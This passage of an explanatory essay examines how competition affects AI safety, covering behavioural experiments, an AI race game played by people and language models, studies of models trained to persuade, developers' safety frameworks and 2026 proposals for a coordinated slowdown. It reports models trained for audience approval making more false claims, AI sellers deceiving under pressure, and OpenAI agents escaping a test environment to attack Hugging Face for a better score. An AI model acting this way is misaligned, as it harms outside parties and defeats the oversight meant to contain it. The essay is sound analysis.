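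The teams ran very different tests. In one experiment, people solved puzzles for five minutes, reported their own scores and earned £0.10 for each answer they said was correct. Competitors earned another £0.70 if they reported more than a randomly chosen rival, and the team measured how much people exaggerated. In another, people moved sliders to the middle of a scale, and the best of 25 competitors won £10. Everybody then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity. A third team gave competitors only symbolic medals, then let them raise or lower one another's earnings at a small cost to themselves.

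On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 times in 100. The effect varied widely between designs, with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the average. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition improves behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten, so a team that ran only one experiment could easily have concluded that competition makes people behave better.

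Even the small average effect is somewhat uncertain. Huber and colleagues had the teams rate one another's designs, and the better-rated half shows no clear effect. Excluding the four experiments in which dropout rates differed between the two groups lowers the average effect to 0.066.

These results do not contradict the evidence that garages pass more cars when they have rivals nearby, because leniency wins a garage customers, whereas giving less to a charity after a slider-moving contest does not help anyone win it. Immoral behaviour did help people win in 26 of the 45 designs. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between those designs and the rest, but 45 designs are too few to detect a moderate difference. The stakes were also low, since the average bonus could not exceed £1.70. People competed only once, against strangers.

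Random assignment also leaves out one way markets change conduct. In the manure trade, dishonest competitors drove honest ones out of business, but they could not do so in these experiments.

### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play an online game modelled on the AI race. They paired players and told each to act for a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player 1 step forward, and Unsafe 1.5 steps. The choices also earned points, shown here with the first player's points first.

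| | Second player: Safe | Second player: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **First player: Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds and nobody knew when the race would end. The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players received 50 each.

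At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60 percent, a player who won after choosing Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20 percent chance of a setback. The loser kept the points from each round and could not suffer a setback.

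In a single round, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the other player does, and two players who choose Unsafe earn more than two who choose Safe. The risk can reverse this over the whole race. The next table shows the points players can expect from a race of average length if they never change their choice.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | One Unsafe, one Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
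| 10% | 59 each | 61 each | 109 and 5 |
| 60% | 59 each | 27 each | 49 and 5 |
| 90% | 59 each | 7 each | 12 and 5 |

If the maximum chance of a setback is 60 or 90 percent, players who had to stick to one choice would be in an assurance game, where each does best by matching the other. But the players in the experiment could choose again every round, which makes it hard for both to keep playing Safe. Against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a 90 percent maximum, that move carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback and raises the player's expected total from 59 to 99.

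Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected players' taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict their play. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both versions, perhaps because an occasional Unsafe move adds little risk in either.

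In the 10 percent version, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. People may therefore respond to a large enough difference in risk. But the versions ran at different times and drew different people. South Africans made up 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent version and 23 percent in the 60 percent version. The difference in how often players chose Unsafe was no longer statistically clear in an analysis that accounted for nationality and paired players' influence on each other.

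### What the players responded to

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Patterns found this way are weaker evidence than successful predictions, because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players followed their rivals. In the fullest analysis, a rival's Unsafe move in the previous round had a coefficient of 0.607 on the log-odds scale (*p* = 0.002). For a player who has just played Safe, is level with the rival and would otherwise have an even chance of choosing Unsafe, this raises the chance to about 65 percent.

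The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind makes players less careful, has weaker support. The coefficient for each step of lead was −0.296 (*p* = 0.048), which means the same player would choose Unsafe about 43 percent of the time when one step ahead and 57 percent when one step behind. But this coefficient applies only after both players had chosen Safe. After both had chosen Unsafe, the coefficients add up to about +0.2, so players who were behind were, if anything, slightly more careful. If the analysis ignores what each player did in the first round, the coefficient of −0.296 also shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer statistically significant.

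Even the tendency to follow a rival is less certain than it looks. The researchers preregistered a type of analysis that allows for some pairs being more inclined to play Unsafe than others. In that analysis, the coefficient for the rival's last move is 0.282 (*p* = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting any of these coefficients as cause and effect, because every move depends on everything both players did before.

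Every player in this experiment had a rival, so the results cannot show whether competition made anyone less careful. Testing that would require a comparison group of players who earned a prize for their own progress and had no rival.

A reckless player also risked only their own earnings, whereas in the models of AI races one developer's failure hurts everyone. People might be more reckless when somebody else would bear the loss, or more careful because they would feel guilty. The experiment can't show which, because a player's setback hurt nobody else. Losing the race also protected a player from a setback, whereas coming second would not protect a developer from an AI catastrophe. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that, with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who faces an Unsafe rival therefore does well to stay half a step behind.

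### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game against copies of themselves (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). The models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe during the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
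| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Pham and colleagues advise against reading these results as a ranking of how responsible the models are, because a model can give a valid answer without following the game. They tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4 percent of the time and always looked up the points for a single round correctly. But it could work out the current state of the race only 37.0 percent of the time, and how a move would change that state only 22.2 percent of the time. If a model can't keep track of the steps, its moves can't be a reaction to having fallen behind.

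Pham and colleagues ran this full test on Qwen alone, so the seven models in the table may keep count much better, as larger models usually do. Still, the result is a reason to test how well a model understands a game before drawing conclusions from its choices.

Wording also affected Qwen's choices more than it should have. When the researchers gave Qwen a card with the consequences of each choice worked out, its share of Unsafe choices rose from 52.0 to 60.8 percent, though the rules were the same. In another test, they replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and set the game in different stories. The story affected Qwen's choices when P meant Safe, but not when Q meant Safe.

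Instructions had the largest effect. Pham and colleagues varied the prompt's description of the company's executive from very cautious to very fond of risk. Changing it from the first extreme to the second raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50.5 and 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, scores for risk tolerance had almost no connection with how they played. If companies let AI agents make such decisions, the instructions they give the agents may therefore matter more than how close the race is.

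The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. In many of the race models, danger grows with the number of competitors. Neither language model's rate rose steadily, but this is a poor test of that prediction because the points for each round also changed with the number of players.

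### Training models to win over an audience

The models in the race game had already been trained. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when competition shapes the training itself. The title alludes to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used the god Moloch as a symbol of competition that destroys what the competitors value.

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: selling products, campaigning for political candidates and posting about news events. For each product, the model wrote two sales pitches. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated 20 customers with different life stories, who compared the pitches and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version of the method, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. The other two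 tasks worked the same way, with voters and social media users in place of customers.

Afterwards the trained models competed against their untrained versions on new products, candidates and events. A further model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content such as false claims. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout. These are the results for the second version of the method:

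| Task | Model | Contests won against untrained version | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

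Some of the new falsehoods were small. One product description did not mention what a watch case was made of, and the trained model called it silicone. A news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80. El and Zou also looked for populist campaign language and for posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour. Harm increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across both methods and all the kinds of harm they measured.

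The paper's summary makes the trade-off look worse by pairing some results from different trained models. It reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from Llama trained with the first version of the method and the second from Llama trained with the other. With the first version, deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7 percent. The summary's election figures, a 4.9 percent gain in votes and 22.3 percent more disinformation, also come from two different models. Its social media figures both come from the same trained model, Qwen, which gained 7.5 points and produced 188.6 percent more disinformation.

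The 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing is also small in absolute terms, about three more pitches in every thousand. The checker reviewed the pitches three times, and in two of those rounds it flagged exactly the same share before and after training. The increase in Qwen's social media disinformation is much more reliable, since it was about the same size in every round.

False claims explain little of Llama's success in sales. Llama won 59 more contests per thousand than an even split, but only about three more pitches per thousand contained a false claim. Unless the checker missed most false claims, the model won mainly by writing more appealing pitches. In that case, a seller could discard the dishonest pitches and keep almost all of the gain. On this evidence, a rule against false claims would take very few sales from honest or dishonest sellers, so the result is more hopeful than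 the paper's title suggests.

### How far a simulated audience can be trusted

El and Zou tested one of their results on people. They showed people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one written after, and asked which made them more likely to buy. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, close to the 55.9 percent among simulated customers. So the gain in persuasiveness carries over to people, at least for product descriptions.

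The test does not show that people would keep rewarding false claims. The participants, like the simulated customers, saw only the descriptions. Someone who buys the watch case can discover that it isn't silicone, return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented facts. Their experiment therefore resembles Akerlof's market for used cars, in which buyers cannot judge quality before they pay, and is weaker evidence about businesses with regular customers, such as bakeries.

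The results also depend on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the training with customers, voters and users described only by characteristics such as age, sex and income, instead of by a life story. The trained models again became more persuasive, but harm increased in only 13 of 20 comparisons. False product claims and populist language still rose, while election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

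El and Zou point out that a simulated audience may become more realistic if people let AI assistants shop for them. The seller's model would then be trying to persuade another model, as it did in training. The effect of lying on sales would depend on whether the assistant checked the seller's claims.

It is also unclear how much of the harm competition caused. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, and extra training can make a model less accurate whatever the training rewards. A model trained on messages picked at random would have helped to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of extra training. The experiment shows what can happen when developers reward a model for pleasing an audience that can't check the facts. Competition gives companies a stronger reason to do this, but a monopolist that wanted to sell more could do it too.

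Suppliers of AI models can limit such training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election messages through OpenAI's service, the system rejected the job. They found no similar restriction on training for sales or social media.

### Rivalry and other kinds of pressure

Language models behave worse under economic pressure even when they have no rival. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten models chose which memes to offer. All ten picked harmful memes more often, by an average of 14.83 percentage points, when the prompt put their economic survival at stake. Leading models also mentioned the harm less often in their reasoning. A struggling monopolist might put its AI agents under the same pressure.

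*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) compares a price war with two other kinds of pressure, higher platform fees and heavy debt. Language models acted as sellers in a simulated online market. Buyers could rely only on a seller's reputation in one version of the market, while in the other, warrants also backed the sellers' claims. With warrants, deception almost disappeared when sellers faced higher fees or debt. In a price war, deception was about as common with warrants as without them. A prompt told the sellers about each kind of pressure, so they may have been reacting partly to its description of a price war. If the result holds in real markets, a safeguard that curbs deception by sellers in financial trouble may still fail when rivals cut prices.

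## Anthropic's plan to make developers compete on safety

El and Zou trained language models on customers' choices, and the models learned to write whatever the customers preferred. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, hopes competition can push AI developers towards safety in the same way, if enough people prefer safe developers. He calls this a race to the top, in which competitors raise a standard because staff, customers or the public reward those who do.

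### How a race to the top would work

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a plan in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, people reward it for doing so, and rivals copy the practice to win those people back. He denies that he means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is recruiting. Many people have joined Anthropic because they admired one of its practices, and he asks them to mention that practice to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Rivals can also copy the safety methods Anthropic publishes, which takes fewer resources than inventing their own. When Anthropic publishes detailed analyses of risk, the public can oversee the whole industry better.

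Amodei compares these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because nobody directs them and people underestimate them. The comparison fits Anthropic's rivals better than Anthropic, since Smith's merchant intends only his own gain and Amodei wants to change the industry. A rival that only wants to hire good engineers will still copy the practice, and the public benefits whatever the motive. Line 2 of the invisible-hand argument, that a competitor earns more by giving people what they want, holds here as long as recruits want safety and can tell which company provides it.

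Recruits know the field and often have friends inside the companies, so they can judge better than most customers. But what they say they want may be misleading. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but points out that candidates have a reason to praise Anthropic's practices, since doing so makes them seem a good fit. A rival may then overestimate how much those practices matter to other recruits. That mistake would usually do good, but the rival would stop making it if it found that it could hire just as well without the practices.

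### Harms that customers notice

Some people argue that competition threatens safety only when the harm falls on people who aren't customers. Customers avoid products that hurt them, so carmakers advertise crash-test results. But most victims of a biological weapon would not be customers of the developer whose model helped build it.

An episode at OpenAI partly supports this argument. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and endorsed bad ideas. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28 without an order from a regulator.

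However, in its own account, published that May, OpenAI also blamed the way it had used customers' opinions. It had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the users who tried the new version before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. People evidently enjoyed flattering answers one at a time and objected once they saw the pattern. Customers can force a company to fix a fault, but they can also demand something that is bad for them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that it gave the old model back to paying customers within days. Some of the protesters missed the old model's warmth.

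Customers may also decline to pay for safety. In 1956 Ford offered seat belts for $27, and only 2 percent of buyers took them. A close contest can also make competitors accept dangers to themselves, as hockey players did when skating without helmets. So competition can reduce safety even when no outsider is at risk, but customers who suffer from a fault can at least complain and leave.

Large harms to outsiders are harder to correct. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) observe in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a company cannot pay more than it has, so it may give too little weight to the worst disasters. A company worth $1 trillion loses at most $1 trillion, whether it does $1 trillion of damage or $50 trillion.

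Smaller harms to outsiders can still change a company's behaviour. In a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents got around their safeguards during a test and attacked outside systems. According to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, OpenAI temporarily slowed its scaling, paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and tightened its controls. This incident had an identifiable victim and left time to change course, which may not be true of a catastrophe.

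Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argues that AI companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. He points out that Meta delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that rivals do the same. But Muse is a personal agent, so many of its failures would hurt Meta's own customers. The delay is therefore weak evidence that companies will guard against dangers that fall mostly on other people.

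### Small faults that buyers miss

Customers can only punish faults they detect. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) examines how good customers' information has to be. In the paper's model, firms use machines whose software divides output between consumer goods and new machines running the same software. An efficient machine makes exactly one copy of itself and devotes the rest of its output to consumer goods. Occasionally, an error creates a machine that makes slightly more copies.

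If buyers know exactly what software each machine runs, the market can limit the machines that copy themselves too much. These machines sell for very little, so firms gain nothing by making them and give them less electricity. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the ones that copy themselves too much multiply faster than the others. Eventually the machines produce only more machines, and people have nothing to consume.

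Good but imperfect information does not prevent this. Suppose buyers get a reading of how many copies a machine made. The reading can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, and larger errors are steadily less likely. An efficient machine makes one copy, so its reading is never above 1.1. Suppose buyers also destroy all the copies made by any machine with a reading above 1.1.

| Copies a faulty machine makes | Chance that buyers detect it | Average number of copies that survive |
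|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |

The machine with the smaller fault displaces the one with the larger fault. More accurate readings would reveal smaller faults, but a still smaller one would always go undetected. Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient outcome is unstable unless buyers can see the software perfectly.

Their model gives a reason to doubt that prices alone can remove faults that buyers can barely see, even when every buyer would pay to avoid them. It doesn't predict that people will run out of goods, because it leaves out engineers who repair software and governments that inspect it. At the rate in the table, the faulty machines would also need about 140 generations to double, which might give people time to notice that goods were becoming scarce.

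### Which practices have spread

Several of Anthropic's practices have appeared at other companies, some of them quickly.

| Practice | Anthropic | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| A framework for managing catastrophic risks | September 2023 | OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 |
| Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | October 2024 | OpenAI in April 2025 |
| Filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons | May 2025 | Some other developers |
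| Employee-like access for outside evaluators | Promised in September 2026 | OpenAI promised the same soon afterwards |

Anthropic (2026) credits its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. But governments were also pressing for frameworks. Britain asked leading companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks. The dates alone cannot separate the effect of Anthropic's example from that of government pressure.

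The evidence is more direct for the reports on capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges in a footnote that the company's reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy. Another footnote credits Meta's framework with helping to shape OpenAI's criteria for which dangers to track. So developers borrow from one another, and not only from Anthropic.

Laws in California and New York and a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act now require large developers to publish such frameworks. These requirements may be the most important result of the early voluntary policies, because a law also binds companies that don't care what recruits think.

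Other parts of Anthropic's plan worked less well. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models did so well on quick tests of biological knowledge that it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, and the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that better models were available before the studies ended. Rivals will not feel much pressure to match a precaution if nobody can show that it is necessary.

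### Shorter tests and late reports

A company can copy a safety framework and still rush its tests. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its latest models, down from months. Testers blamed pressure to stay ahead of rivals. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation may well explain part of the time saved, but a person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

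Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish its model card, which describes the model's safety tests, until about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental, but that label made little difference to people who could already use the model. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

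These cases don't prove that rivalry caused the haste, since a company without rivals may also rush. But both companies had already adopted safety frameworks, so the spread of frameworks is a poor measure of how carefully developers test.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It may then adjust its safeguards only if:

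- it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. One argument for the clause is that protecting a second model prevents less harm if criminals can already get help from an unprotected one. The last condition also stops OpenAI from making its safeguards weaker than the careless developer's, but this means that developer's safeguards determine how far OpenAI can lower its own. If the careless developer's safeguards score 20 on some scale and OpenAI's score 80, OpenAI could in principle drop to 21.

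The condition on overall risk is meant to prevent such a large drop, but it is weaker if several companies use it. Suppose five developers each relax a safeguard, adding 1 percentage point each to the chance of a disaster. Each may judge that its own change doesn't meaningfully increase the risk, but together they add 5 points. OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework in May as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

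Anthropic originally made a stricter promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept risks acceptable, but it had an escape clause. Williams and Freund trace the clause back to the 2023 version, where it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

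In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. Under the July 8 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic expects to carry out some measures whatever others do, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them alone.

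The policy also contains promises that depend on competitors. The first two in this table concern models that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own protection is at least as good |
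| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, the most dangerous situation in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it would use its own judgment at the time.

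Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals are careful or far behind. The starting point matters when nobody has good evidence about their rivals. If two developers each wait for strong evidence that the other is careful, both may remain hasty even though both would prefer to be careful.

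After initial doubts, Williams and Freund came to see the revision more positively. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They also prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep, and they welcome its new public reports on overall risk. But a race to the top depends on rivals copying the leader, and rivals can also copy a leader that weakens its commitments. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

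### Leading the field also speeds it up

Amodei admits that although a leading company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards, being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that it draws others into both races. He thinks that even the "top" is far too low. If he is right, better practices do not make up for bringing the danger closer, because they would still be unable to handle it.

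Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20 percent without Anthropic, and that Anthropic raises it to 25 percent by leading and so speeding up the field. The example it sets for other developers must then cut the risk by a fifth just to get back to 20 percent. If Anthropic stayed in second place, it might raise the risk to only 22.5 percent. A weaker example that cut this by 15 percent would then bring it down to 19.1 percent, below the original 20. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but Amodei would need some estimate of them to show that leading is worthwhile.

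Mowshowitz stresses that Amodei himself thinks a company can lead a race to the top without having the best models, though Amodei says this is less effective when the company is behind. Anthropic had taken a harder line earlier in the autumn, if the policy advocate Nathan Calvin quoted it correctly. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin cited the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place", its deals for $500 billion of computing power, and its large spending on speeding up AI research.

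Amodei's main answer is that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. His examples include delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological requests very strictly and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were major sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced some of them. They are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but much weaker evidence about whether its rivals would have moved more slowly without it.

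Amodei also argues that careful developers have to be near the front to influence how others build AI, and that stopping development altogether is neither possible nor desirable. He now wants the whole field to slow down together, which would lessen the drawbacks of his plan if others agreed.

### If someone less careful would build it anyway

People often justify joining a dangerous race by arguing that someone less careful will otherwise win it. Askell and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which the winner thinks its own system is worse than having no such system, but better than the one a rival would have built.

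For the argument to work, several things must be true:

1. Somebody else would build the system anyway, and about as soon. A delay of several years could give safety researchers time to reduce the danger.
2. That developer really would be less careful.
3. The newcomer would stay careful under the pressure of the race.
4. Joining would not make the others so much faster or more careless that it cancelled the benefit.

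Suppose a careless company has no serious rival, and its system has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. A more careful company could build a system with a 20 percent chance. If it joins the race and wins half the time, the average risk falls to 25 percent. But if the close race leads both companies to cut their testing, the risk may rise to 30 percent for the careful company's system and 40 percent for the careless one's. The average would then be 35 percent, and the careful company would have made the world more dangerous by joining, even though it is still the more careful of the two.

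Developers can easily believe that the second condition holds but have difficulty checking it, because each knows its own good intentions better than its rivals' and has a financial reason to think well of itself.

The argument that someone else will build a dangerous system anyway can also be self-fulfilling. In an assurance game, each company would hold back if it expected the others to do the same. If each expects the others to build the system, all of them build it, and each can correctly say that the others would have gone ahead even if it had held back. This is true because of what the companies expect of one another, and they could try to change those expectations, for example by letting one another inspect their work.

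The history of the field gives some support to this worry. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for somebody other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that year with several others. Former OpenAI employees who wanted a greater focus on safety founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2023 Musk started xAI, saying that he would pause advanced AI if he could but that a pause was unrealistic. The founders of each company hoped it would be a better alternative to the existing ones, but it also added another competitor.

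Some developers probably would continue whatever the others did, so the argument is not always circular. But if a company's departure would barely slow the field, the company may also have little influence on the field's safety. Even a sound argument for joining the race would not settle whether a competitor may do what would otherwise be wrong.

### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell and colleagues examined how developers could avoid such a race in 2019, when Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist. They thought companies were more likely to cooperate on safety if:

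- they trusted one another more;
- they gained more when everybody was careful;
- a careful company lost less when its rival was hasty;
- a hasty company gained less when its rival was careful;
- everybody lost more when all were hasty.

These conditions can work together. In the prisoner's dilemma between developers A and B, each got 3 from mutual care and 2 from mutual haste, but haste was the better choice however much they trusted each other. If customers and recruits punish a developer that is hasty alone, cutting its payoff from 4 to 2, care becomes the better choice when the chance that the rival will be careful is above one half. If they also reward a developer that is careful alone, raising its payoff from 1 to 1.5, that chance only has to be above one third. A race to the top could work this way, by making each developer's best choice depend on how much it trusts the other to be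 careful.

Askell and colleagues recommended that companies correct mistaken beliefs about their rivals, do safety research together, open their work to oversight and reward those that meet high standards. They warned that cooperation would be harder if one sudden advance could decide the race, because companies would have no later chance to reward or punish one another.

Askell and colleagues also asked why drug companies, which gain a great deal by being first, do not race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. Voluntary standards have had mixed success in other industries. The American nuclear industry's scheme for inspecting power plants has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Askell and colleagues suggested this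 may be because the nuclear scheme has an agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor it and impose real penalties.

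## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development together

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let the world pause AI development together. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, the next week OpenAI proposed an international organization that could slow the most advanced work when necessary. The idea of a coordinated slowdown attracted much more support after an accident in July.

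### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a closed environment during a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broken into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's. The agents were trying to get a better score on the test. The research institute METR later found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

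OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It also stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then restarted them one by one as they met stricter security rules. On August 18 its largest planned training run was still on hold. Smaller runs and work on customer products continued. The new monitoring system adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power the monitored models use.

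OpenAI also slowed work on a model called Astra as a precaution. Astra had played no part in the attack, but early tests suggested that it might be dangerously good at hacking. By mid-September, however, a limited group of customers was using it. A company can evidently slow down for a few weeks when its rivals don't, especially after an embarrassing failure of its own, but this is weak evidence that it would hold back for a year.

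### What the employees asked for

On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI progress so that safety work keeps up, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that experts thought companies needed neutral, government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold them all to the same rules.

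The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed. He found the absence of Musk's xAI conspicuous. These percentages are too small to show what most employees think, but many signatories were senior enough to know how their companies make decisions.

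Leo Gao of OpenAI argued that everybody had to coordinate because nobody was willing to stop alone. This reasoning fits a prisoner's dilemma, but it would also fit an assurance game in which nobody trusted the others to stop.

### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face did little damage only because their abilities were limited. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

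He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from their misbehaviour. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thought researchers could make good use of an extra year or two. He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives a team of outsiders, such as METR, continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
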